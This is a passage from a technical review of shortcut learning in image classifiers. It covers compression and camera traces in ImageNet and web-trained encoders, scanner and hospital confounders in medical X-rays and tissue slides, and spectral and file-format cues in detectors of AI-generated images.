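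Some of the measured association may be due to chance. In a table with many classes, few settings and no real association, $V$ is roughly the square root of the number of classes divided by the number of images. That is about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k, which has 1.28 million images, and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million. Unless the published values already correct for this, the true associations are even weaker than they look, though ImageNet-21k still has the stronger one.

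For four network designs, the versions trained on ImageNet-21k held clearer traces than those trained on ImageNet-1k, and compression interfered more with their object recognition. This fits the explanation, but ImageNet-21k also has about ten times as many images and finer distinctions between classes, either of which could make a network more sensitive to small details.

### Tying compression to the class on purpose

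Stojnić and colleagues therefore created associations of known strength. They defined 22 compression settings, combining 11 quality levels with the two ways of storing colour, and assigned one at random to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. $V$ roughly equals that probability. Even at 100%, the setting can't identify a class, because about 45 classes share each one, but it rules out the other 955 or so.

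A separate ResNet-50 was trained on each version. As the association got stronger, probes predicted the compression setting from the embeddings more accurately, and compression interfered more with object recognition. Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed for weak associations but dropped for strong ones. Accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same rule as the training images. A developer who tested only on images from the same source as the training data would have mistaken the shortcut for an improvement.

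Probes also became better at predicting the amount of resizing, the camera maker and the aperture. The researchers had not tied any of these to the classes, so they conclude that the network learned to use low-level traces in general. Two vision transformers gave similar results, as did a version of the experiment that tied the amount of resizing to the class.

When compression was not associated with class in the training images, the probe for compression did little better than guessing, and worse than it did on a network trained on the original images. Stojnić and colleagues take this to confirm that the original ImageNet contains a usable association. But compressing each class in 22 random ways is also a form of data augmentation that trains a network to ignore compression, which could lower the probe's score even if the original images contained no association.

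The researchers also trained networks on pictures of the ImageNet classes made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and saved all the pictures with the same high-quality setting. These networks still encoded traces about as strongly as networks trained on photographs did. The researchers suggest that the generator may imitate the traces in its training pictures. If it doesn't, networks can become sensitive to compression even when compression isn't associated with class.

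### Camera settings in captioned web images

Vision-language encoders learn from captions, so Stojnić and colleagues also examined the images in Re-LAION-2B that have EXIF tags. Software sorted the captions into 6,238 topics, which served as labels. Pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, as one would expect, since photographers stand far from the players. Pictures of weddings and eyewear differ in aperture, and pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time.

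The researchers drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each and described the camera by the combination of its maker, aperture, exposure time and ISO. The first subset was a random sample, with a $V$ of 0.255 between topic and camera. For the second, they kept only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination, which raised $V$ to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered $V$ to 0.166. These values are not comparable with those for ImageNet, which concern compression and come from a table of a very different shape.

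They then trained encoders on each subset by CLIP's method. Camera type interfered most with the encoders trained on the stronger subset and tended to interfere least with those trained on the weaker one, which were also the best at recognising objects. This is better evidence about natural correlations than the compression experiment, because the pictures kept their own camera traces and the middle subset reflects the web as it is. However, the subsets are small, since CLIP-type encoders often learn from hundreds of millions of images or more.

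### Encoding a trace and using it

In the LAION experiment, camera type interfered more with the encoders trained on the stronger subset, but probes did not consistently recover camera attributes more easily from their embeddings. Probes can show that an embedding contains a trace, but they don't show whether a prediction depends on it.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one that rises with how cat-like the picture is and one that rises with compression. A probe can read the compression perfectly, yet a linear cat classifier can ignore it by giving the second number a weight of zero. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares both numbers, so compression can change its answer. So the nearest-neighbour tests may overstate the effect for a developer who trains a linear classifier on well-balanced images. If compression correlates with the label in the developer's images, training will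 give the second number a large weight, and compression will matter more than those tests suggest.

Stojnić and colleagues also probed the five successive blocks of layers in ResNet-50. In all the networks, the compression setting was already easy to read after the second block and easier still after the third. In deeper blocks, it became harder to read in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but kept getting easier in the one trained with a strong association between compression and class. Early layers respond to fine detail whatever the task, so finding a trace there is weak evidence that it affects the final prediction. Resizing followed the same two patterns, although the researchers had tied only compression to the class.

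### Detecting generated images

Sensitivity to faint traces can also be useful. Earlier work had found that CLIP's embeddings separate photographs from AI-generated images well, and Stojnić and colleagues suspected that the same low-level information was responsible. They tested their ResNet-50 networks as detectors by giving each image its nearest neighbour's label, real or generated.

The network trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3% accuracy over 19 test sets, not much better than chance. The researchers report noticeably better detection by the networks trained with strong associations between compression and class. That supports their suspicion, but these are weak detectors, and the comparison doesn't directly test how CLIP detects generated images. A detector can also score higher because the real and generated images in a test have different file formats.

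### Augmentation and an adversarial layer

Self-supervised encoders usually train on heavily altered pictures, and Ramos and colleagues suspected that this makes them less sensitive to camera and processing traces. They trained a CLIP-type encoder with and without random colour changes (colour jitter), conversion to greyscale, and blur. The alterations greatly reduced the information that probes could recover about processing, and less consistently reduced information about the camera. Such alterations can't fully explain why some encoders hold weaker traces, because SigLIP, another vision-language encoder, holds weaker compression traces than CLIP even though it was trained without such heavy alterations.

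Stojnić and colleagues tested the same three alterations on ResNet-50. Blur alone made the network less sensitive to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera traces. Using all three together reduced its sensitivity to both.

Their second remedy works on an encoder that somebody else has already trained. It adds one linear layer $f$, which turns each embedding $x$ into a new one of the same length. A second linear layer $h$ tries to predict the compression setting from the new embedding. The two take turns. First $h$ learns to predict the setting while $f$ stays fixed, and then $f$ changes so as to make $h$ fail. After ten such rounds, $h$ is thrown away. When it is $f$'s turn, training minimises

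$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} = &-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i} \log s(z_i, x_i) \\ &-\frac{\beta}{N^2}\sum_{i\neq j,\; m_i=m_j} \log\big(1-s(z_i, z_j)\big) \\ &+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{M}\,\Big\|\,h(z_i)\right)\end{aligned}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $x_i$ and $z_i = f(x_i)$ are the old and new embeddings of image $i$, $m_i$ is its compression setting, and $M$ is the number of settings. The similarity of two embeddings is $s(a,b) = \sigma(a \cdot b/\tau)$, where $a \cdot b$ is their dot product, $\tau$ sets the scale, and $\sigma$ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. The first line keeps each new embedding similar to the old one. The second pushes apart the embeddings of images with the same compression setting. The third measures how far $h$'s prediction is from giving every setting equal probability. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were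 40, 20 and 1.

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. The first three rows show a fresh probe's accuracy, in per cent. The last three show, in percentage points, how much recognition depended on which images had matching traces.

| Measure | No remedy | Augmentation | Linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for compression (guessing: 16.7) | 37.3 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 24.7 |
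| Probe for resizing (guessing: 33.3) | 63.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 46.9 |
| Probe for camera maker (guessing: 11.1) | 23.8 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| Accuracy on objects | 78.2 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| Effect of compression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Effect of resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Effect of camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The linear layer cut the effect of compression from 2.7 points to 0.8, but a probe could still identify the compression setting 31% of the time. Most of the trace remained, but it interfered much less. Together, the two remedies reduced accuracy on objects by 1.7 points. When Stojnić and colleagues added the layer to large pretrained encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, it reduced their sensitivity, and their accuracy on objects stayed the same or rose slightly.

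Augmentation also raised ResNet-50's accuracy on three out-of-distribution tests: from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C (photographs with noise, blur and similar damage), from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions), and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings). Some of the improvement is probably unrelated to camera or compression traces, because training on greyscale pictures better prepares a network for drawings without colour.

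The linear layer is more informative here because its training changed only the JPEG settings. It improved many of the pretrained encoders on these tests, especially those that had been most sensitive to traces, but it sometimes worsened less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2.

### Whether suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

The linear layer learned only from compression settings, but it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera type. Stojnić and colleagues point out that this contradicts an earlier study of visible shortcuts, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), which found that suppressing one shortcut often strengthened another.

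Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which classifiers must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, 95% of the cars appear against a matching background, such as an alley or a forest road, and 95% appear beside a matching object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 15 percentage points of accuracy when only the background was mismatched, 11 when only the object was, and 69 when both were.

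Some remedies require labels showing which training pictures contain the shortcut. One gives extra weight to the groups of pictures that the network handles worst. With labels for the background only, it reduced the accuracy lost to a wrong background from 15 points to 4, but increased the accuracy lost to a wrong object from 11 points to 27. Another discards pictures until all the groups are the same size. With labels for the object only, it eliminated the loss from a wrong object, but increased the loss from a wrong background from 15 points to 60. When one cue stops predicting the label, the other still predicts it correctly 95% of the time and is still easier to learn than the shape of the car. With labels for both cues, these remedies reduced both losses, though some lowered overall accuracy substantially.

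Li and colleagues' evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. They found that many ImageNet pictures of cardboard boxes carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on the "carton" class by 40 points. In another experiment, they retrained only the network's last layer on images with altered textures. This made the network less dependent on texture, but the watermark's boost to "carton" accuracy grew from 30 points to 36. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so this six-point increase amounts to three pictures.

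Li and colleagues found a remedy that avoided the problem. It trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image. It also trains a classifier that estimates which kind a new image most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the losses fell to 2 points for a wrong background, 3 for a wrong object and 6 for both. Users of the method must know in advance which shortcuts to alter.

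The two studies may be compatible. A background and a cow are separate parts of a picture, so a network can stop using one and still use the other. Compression, resizing and sharpening, by contrast, all change fine detail, so a network that becomes less sensitive to fine detail loses several of these cues at once. Stojnić and colleagues did not test whether their remedies made networks rely more on backgrounds or watermarks, as the results of Li and colleagues would predict.

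Comparing encoders across the studies also suggests that visible and invisible shortcuts are separate problems. Compression and camera type affected self-supervised encoders least and vision-language encoders most. In tests by Li and colleagues, however, the self-supervised encoder MoCo v3 relied more on watermarks and backgrounds than a supervised network of the same design, while the vision-language encoder CLIP relied on them less. They tested CLIP by matching pictures to class names and MoCo v3 through a trained linear layer, so the test method may explain part of that difference.

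## Scanner, hospital and patient cues in medical images

In hospitals, the choice of imaging machine can depend strongly on the patient's condition, whereas in web photographs the camera often has little to do with the subject. A patient who can walk goes to the radiology department, but one who is too ill to move gets an X-ray in bed from a portable machine, which may come from a different maker and use different settings. The traces that each machine leaves in the pixels then predict disease.

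*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a case at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The inpatient wards used portable Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the X-rays from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. A network trained to tell the two sources apart made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The hospital had stored the emergency images with inverted brightness, which made air look white, and with distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

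### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The ward test and the first section's pneumonia example both come from a study in which Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, but the labels also differed. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even if the report only mentioned it as a possibility.

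A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

The pooled figure is higher because the hospital predicts the label. At the rates above, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. If a model ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, it would rank a random pneumonia case above a random image without pneumonia in about 73% of pairs. In another 25%, both images would come from the same hospital and tie, and each tie counts as half. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

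To test the effect of the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals, they built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. The table gives the AUC of the networks trained on these sets, both on new images from the same mixture and on the Indiana images.

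| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Same mixture | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network scored higher on its own mixture of hospitals as the difference in their pneumonia rates grew. When the rates were equal, it no longer scored higher on that mixture than on Indiana's images. The fall in its Indiana scores is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap.

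Balancing therefore made the test score more reliable, but it didn't produce the best model. The network trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH images, with their very unequal rates, scored 0.815 in Indiana. It had several times as many training images, so a developer who discards images to balance the hospitals may reduce performance more than the shortcut would.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal token that marks left or right was one cue, but not the only one. The network's last layer divides an image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in how the images were acquired, processed or compressed may explain this. The regional results are weaker evidence of a cue spread across the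 image than they seem, because each region also draws on a wide area around it and could pick up a token some distance away.

*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) deals with one acquisition cue, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. Staff usually image standing patients from back to front and bedridden patients from front to back, so the direction predicts illness. The method trains the pneumonia classifier to be insensitive to the direction, with an adversarial set-up like the one for the linear layer in the previous section. The classifier did better on images from other hospitals than one with standard training, and better than earlier methods for handling confounders.

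### Hip fractures in matched patients

Outside hospitals differ in many ways at once. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) instead used a single dataset and varied which patients they compared. The dataset contained 23,557 hip X-rays, about 3% of them with a fracture, along with five patient traits (such as age and a recent fall) and 14 details of the hospital process (such as the scanner and the department).

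They passed the X-rays through a network pretrained on everyday photographs and trained simple classifiers on its output. These could predict all 19 variables better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. For the fracture itself it was 0.78. The hospital details without any image did better, at 0.89. (*SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in medical embeddings, cites perfect prediction of fractures from the scanner's identity, but the perfect score was for recognising the scanner.)

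Badgeley and colleagues then paired the 207 fracture images in the test set with different groups of fracture-free images. The AUC was 0.77 when they chose the fracture-free images at random and 0.76 when they matched the patients by age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when they matched all five patient traits, and to 0.52, no better than guessing, when they also matched the hospital details.

The classifier did worse in the fully matched comparison because it wrongly flagged more patients who resembled fracture patients. It flagged 128 of the 204 images without a fracture, compared with 49 of 209 in the random comparison. It flagged about 74% of the fracture images in both comparisons, as expected, since the fractures were the same. A fracture looks much the same whichever scanner takes the image, so a classifier that had learned to recognize fractures should have kept some of its accuracy.

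The result doesn't hold for every fracture detector. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a model that Gale and others built specifically for hip fractures, and its AUC was 0.99 on both random and matched patients. Although that dataset had fewer variables to match, a shortcut can add little to a model that is almost always right. The model in the first test used features learned from everyday photographs, which may not have captured the fracture.

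Confounding can also lead a doctor to count the same evidence twice, for example when the network's score partly reflects a recent fall that the doctor already knows about. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient traits as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but AUC only measures how well the scores rank patients, and double counting could distort the predicted probability of a fracture much more.

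Researchers can match images only on variables they know about, and a study of knee X-rays suggests there might be many. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) recounts that Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from a knee X-ray, with moderate accuracy, whether the patient avoids refried beans. Avoiding beans has no plausible direct effect on the knee, but diet varies with region, background and body weight, which can correlate with a particular clinic and its machine, or with the build of the knee. The article also mentions that networks can find patterns in random numbers. Such chance patterns would not carry over to new patients, so they can't explain accuracy on a proper test set.

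### COVID-19 images from different collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers assembled training sets from whatever images they could get. If the images of infected patients come from one collection and the others from an older one, every difference between the collections predicts the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) describe this way of obtaining data as nearly ideal for learning shortcuts. They found that recent detectors appeared accurate but relied on confounding factors and failed in new hospitals.

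They also argue that success on outside data doesn't prove that a model has learned the disease, because a shortcut may work there too. For example, if both hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, a model that recognises portable machines will pass the test in both.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for the cues in the datasets themselves. Its "detectives" are networks that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. A property is a possible shortcut if its detective can separate the COVID-19 images from the others with an AUC clearly different from 0.5. Both sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an open collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals, one from a single site and two from many. Careful collection seems to help, although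 the test can rule out only the properties that the detectives measure.

Simply adding images may not help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025). The paper offers software that checks a collection before training and flags images for a person to review.

### Site traces in tissue slides

Pathologists examine thin slices of stained tissue, and each laboratory's chemicals and slide scanner affect the colours and fine detail of the image. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) study how these differences between laboratories affect accuracy and bias. Some of the low-frequency shortcuts that Şirin and colleagues found in tissue images may come from such differences.

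*Biased data, biased AI* measured how accurately a network's features identify the institution a slide came from. It used 8,579 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection with contributions from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network pretrained on non-medical pictures identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from KimiaNet, a network of the same design trained to classify cancers from this collection, did so with more than 86% accuracy.

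Specialised training thus made it easier to identify the institution a slide came from. KimiaNet may have learned to use site traces. But institutions may also have submitted different mixes of cancers, so features that describe the cancer would also help identify the institution. Either way, recognising institutions raises a model's score when the test slides are chosen at random. Keeping all of an institution's slides in either the training or the test set avoids this.

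### Race in X-rays after heavy filtering

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. The paper uses self-reported race, which it treats as a social category. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on three large sets of chest X-rays, and between 0.91 and 0.98 when networks were trained on one set and tested on another. Networks also recognised race in chest CT scans, mammograms and neck X-rays.

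The team then tried to find the cue by removing parts of the images. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives the most detailed results. The researchers filtered each chest X-ray to delete the frequencies inside or outside a circle centred on the lowest frequency, or to keep or delete the band between two such circles, and trained a new network on each version. The table gives the AUC for separating White patients from the others, which was 0.94 on unfiltered images. For an image 224 pixels wide, a circle with a diameter of 100 includes waves of up to 50 cycles per image.

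| Band (inner and outer diameter) | Only this band kept | Only this band deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25 to 50 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50 to 75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 75 to 100 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100 to 125 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125 to 150 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 10 to 150 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Every frequency band carried information about race, and no single band was necessary. Low-pass filtering substantially reduced performance only when the filter's diameter was cut to about 10, which leaves around 80 of the 50,176 frequency components and obviously degrades the image. Performance remained high with high-pass filters up to 100 in diameter, at which point the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray.

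The cue was just as hard to locate within the image. Networks trained on one ninth of the image reached an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 with any of the three top squares, but only 0.60 to 0.75 with the bottom ones. Blanking out any one square made little difference to performance. Even 4 by 4 pixel images gave an AUC of at least 0.63.

These experiments differ from the dominant frequency maps described earlier because each network was trained on the filtered images. They show that the information is available throughout the spectrum, but not that one network uses all of it or that the information in each band has the same origin.

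Gichoya and colleagues next checked whether known differences between patients could explain the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, disease labels reached at most 0.61, and a model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density left the AUC at about 0.95. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. Balancing usually shrinks the training set, which may account for some of the drop, but the result fits poorly with the view that disease plays almost no part.

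An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reported an AUC of only 0.66 for predicting race from 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that this result may differ from theirs because Jabbour's team fine-tuned only the model's final layers on one hospital's images.

### Acquisition settings or anatomy

A simple processing difference would produce a cue in every band and almost every patch, so this pattern need not come from the patients' bodies. Suppose one group's X-rays have 10% more contrast. Every wave except the constant one is then 10% stronger, so any band will reveal the group, and so will any patch with some detail. Contrast can differ because of the machine, the exposure or the software that prepares the image for display.

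Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traced part of the models' ability to recognize race to image acquisition settings, and found that correcting for these settings reduced underdiagnosis bias. Underdiagnosis means declaring a sick patient healthy. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues stress that it can leave patients without treatment when they most need it. According to Gichoya and colleagues, that study found that models wrongly declared more Black and female patients healthy than White and male ones.

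An acquisition setting can make a model underdiagnose a racial group without making it worse at ranking patients. Suppose a model's scores average 2 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the model reports disease above a threshold of 1. It misses 16% of sick patients. If another machine's settings lower every score by 0.5, the model misses 31% of the sick patients imaged on that machine, although its AUC among all patients imaged there is still 0.92. If one racial group is imaged on the second machine more often, the model underdiagnoses that group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* also attributes such gaps to the shared decision threshold. In this example, a separate threshold for each machine would close the gap without using race.

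The argument for anatomy is that networks trained to predict race also worked in other hospitals and on other kinds of scan, and still performed well when Gichoya and colleagues trained them on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital. A cue left by the equipment shouldn't hold up under all these changes. The explanations that failed don't rule out anatomy either, because they rely on crude summaries. Two people with the same body-mass index can differ in where they carry fat and in the shape of their ribs, and a network has access to the whole image.

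None of this evidence is decisive. Even with the same equipment, the exposure, the patient's position and the direction of the rays can vary. Hospitals in the same country may also share habits of treating racial groups differently. Gichoya and colleagues point out that two of their datasets came from places where all patients went through the same processes, "presumably independently of race", but the two wards at Mount Sinai are a reason to check that. Nobody has yet measured how much of the effect comes from patients' bodies and how much from the machines, and Gichoya and colleagues say they could not isolate the features responsible. X-raying the same patients on several machines, with the settings varied at random, would help separate the two.

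Even if the cue came from anatomy, it could still be a harmful shortcut if it had nothing to do with the disease in question. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers can remove racial information from medical images, because it survived every alteration that did not ruin the image. They recommend testing models separately by race, sex and age, and designing them for equal outcomes.

### A patient's sex as a diffuse shortcut

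Banerjee and colleagues also found that a network trained only to detect disease encoded information about race. With a new final layer, the network could predict race with an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. But as with compression in the previous section, a network can encode a property without using it.

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on 4,975 X-rays of women with the condition, 4,975 of men without it, and only 25 each of women without it and men with it. They trained a second network on equal numbers from all four groups. On balanced test images, the ResNet-50 trained on the skewed data was right for only 26% of its worst group, and the one trained on balanced data did substantially better. Yet a probe could predict the patient's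 sex almost equally well from both networks, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.91.

Their method, OSCAR, compares where three networks look. The first is the network under test, the second is the balanced one, and the third predicts sex. OSCAR computes a heat map for each network and test image, cuts the maps into regions, and ranks the regions by importance. The median rank of each region over all images gives one ranking per network, $R_{\text{test}}$, $R_{\text{bal}}$ and $R_{\text{sex}}$. Two networks may rank regions alike merely because both look at the chest, so the method first subtracts what the balanced ranking predicts:

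$$e_{\text{test}} = R_{\text{test}} - (a + b\,R_{\text{bal}}), \qquad e_{\text{sex}} = R_{\text{sex}} - (c + d\,R_{\text{bal}})$$

Here $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the values that give the best fit. The correlation between the two remainders measures the shortcut. If it is high, the network under test differs from the balanced one in the direction of the sex predictor.

For ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, the correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92, depending on how Achara and colleagues divided the image into regions. It fell towards zero as they added more exceptions to the training set, while the probe's score barely changed, so the measure tracked reliance much better than the probe. The measure requires a known attribute, a balanced set for comparison, and aligned images. Its statistical tests treat regions as interchangeable, but a coarse heat map gives neighbouring regions similar values, so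 the tests probably overstate significance.

The regions responsible for the correlation were scattered over the X-ray. Achara and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the image, in which case the shortcut comes from the patient's anatomy.

They also tried a remedy that needs no retraining, which turns down the regions linked to sex and turns up those linked to the disease. On photographs of faces, where ResNet-50 had used gender to predict hair colour, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 21% to 75%. On the X-rays, accuracy rose only from 26% to 30%, and with another network, InceptionV3, it fell from 35% to 33%. Pleural effusion doesn't always appear in the same place, so a fixed map can't single it out, and a cue spread over the whole chest leaves few regions to turn down. *RoentMod* (2026) makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays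 to find and correct shortcuts.

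## File format cues in detectors of AI-generated images

A detector of AI-generated images labels each image as real or generated. Both kinds of image can show a cat, so the object is little help, and a faint pattern spread through the frequencies may for once be the right cue. Generators do leave such patterns, but so does JPEG compression. If the photographs in a training set are JPEG files and the generated images aren't, a detector can score well by recognising JPEG compression. It will then label a generated image as real if the image is saved as a JPEG.

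### How doubling a grid copies its spectrum

Most image generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps. Early research on the traces they leave in an image's frequency spectrum focused on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Many GANs double the grid's width and height with a transposed convolution, which inserts zeros between the numbers and then smooths the result with a small set of learned weights.

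Take a row of four pixels with grey levels 100, 120, 140, 120. Its four frequency values are 480, −40, 0 and −40. The two values of −40 together describe a wave that completes one cycle along the row. Inserting zeros gives 100, 0, 120, 0, 140, 0, 120, 0. The eight frequency values of the new row are 480, −40, 0, −40, 480, −40, 0, −40, which is the old spectrum twice over. The same happens for a row $a$ of any length $N$, because the zeros add nothing to the sum:

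$$F_{\text{up}}(k) = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} a_j\, e^{-2\pi i\,(2j)k/(2N)} = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} a_j\, e^{-2\pi i\,jk/N}, \qquad k = 0,\dots,2N-1$$

The right-hand side is the original transform, which repeats after $N$ values.

The smoothing has to remove the second copy. If it sets each new pixel to the average of its two neighbours, the row becomes 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 130, 120, 110 (the last pixel uses the first as its right-hand neighbour). This removes the false four-cycle stripes but leaves a false three-cycle wave with 17% of the amplitude of the genuine one-cycle wave. Copying the nearest pixel instead leaves 41%. Learned weights can be slightly off. If each new pixel takes 0.45 of each neighbour instead of 0.5, it comes out 10% too dark, and the four-cycle stripes return with a strength of 6 grey levels. In the earlier example of a faint wave, a strength of 1 was enough for almost perfect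 detection.

Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) derived this copying effect in *Watch your Up-Convolution*. In a small test network, three learned 3×3 filters could not remove the copies, but three 5×5 filters greatly reduced them when training also penalised errors in the spectrum. A simple classifier that received only the average power at each spatial frequency recognised generated faces with up to 100% accuracy.

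In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each of several GANs and found grid-like patterns. They then trained a linear classifier to separate photographs of faces from faces made by one GAN, StyleGAN. Its accuracy was 75.8% when given pixels and 100% when given their cosine transform.

To check that enlargement was the cause, they trained three versions of StyleGAN on pictures of bedrooms. The linear classifier scored 98.2% on the version that copied the nearest pixel, 86.0% on the one with mild smoothing and 84.2% on the one with stronger smoothing. Smoothing weakened the marks, as expected, but a nonlinear network still perfectly separated the images from all three versions from photographs.

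### Whether generators must leave these marks

Frank and colleagues expected their method to remain usable because all GANs must turn a short list of numbers into a large picture. Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (*A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, 2021) disputed that such spectral marks are inherent to generators. They changed only the last enlargement step in three GANs and compared the spectra of the resulting images with those of real photographs. Inserting zeros always left too much energy at the highest frequencies. Copying the nearest pixel or averaging neighbours avoided this in 22 of 24 experiments, and the pictures looked about as good as before.

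GANs that interpolated in the last step instead of inserting zeros also evaded a detector from *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019), which measures how quickly amplitudes fall off at high frequencies. Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained the detector on images from the unmodified GANs. On generated faces, it detected between 68% and 100% of images from GANs that inserted zeros, but fewer than 1% from those that interpolated. The results were less consistent for StarGAN, which alters existing photographs. Averaging neighbouring pixels removed the excess energy from its images, but copying the nearest pixel did not.

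This shows that generated images need not carry one particular mark, but the modified GANs may have left others. The detector used only three numbers per image and had not been trained on images from modified GANs. Frank and colleagues trained a new classifier for each version of StyleGAN, using the whole spectrum, and could still detect images from generators that interpolate. The two results are consistent if the marks depend on the generator's design, because a detector trained on one design could then miss images from another.

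The same seems to hold for newer generators. Stable Diffusion and similar systems create a small grid of numbers by removing noise step by step, then enlarge it into a picture with the decoder half of an autoencoder, whose encoder half turns pictures into such grids. Passing a generated picture through the same autoencoder again changes it very little, while a photograph changes more. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) used this difference to detect images from four versions of Stable Diffusion. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of photographs, the method caught 94% to 100% of the generated images when it used the generator's exact decoder, but only 7% to 42% when it used a nearly identical one. For one of the four generators, Pandey identified the matching decoder only after seeing the results.

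### JPEG photographs and PNG fakes

A detector can also do well without any of these marks if the real and generated images differ in file format or size. GenImage, a widely used benchmark, combines ImageNet's photographs with about as many images from eight generators. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fake or JPEG?* that the photographs are JPEG files, most of them saved at a quality setting of 96, while the generated images are PNG files, a format that loses no detail. The photographs also vary widely in size, while the generated images come in only four sizes, all square. Five other datasets they examined had a similar mismatch in compression.

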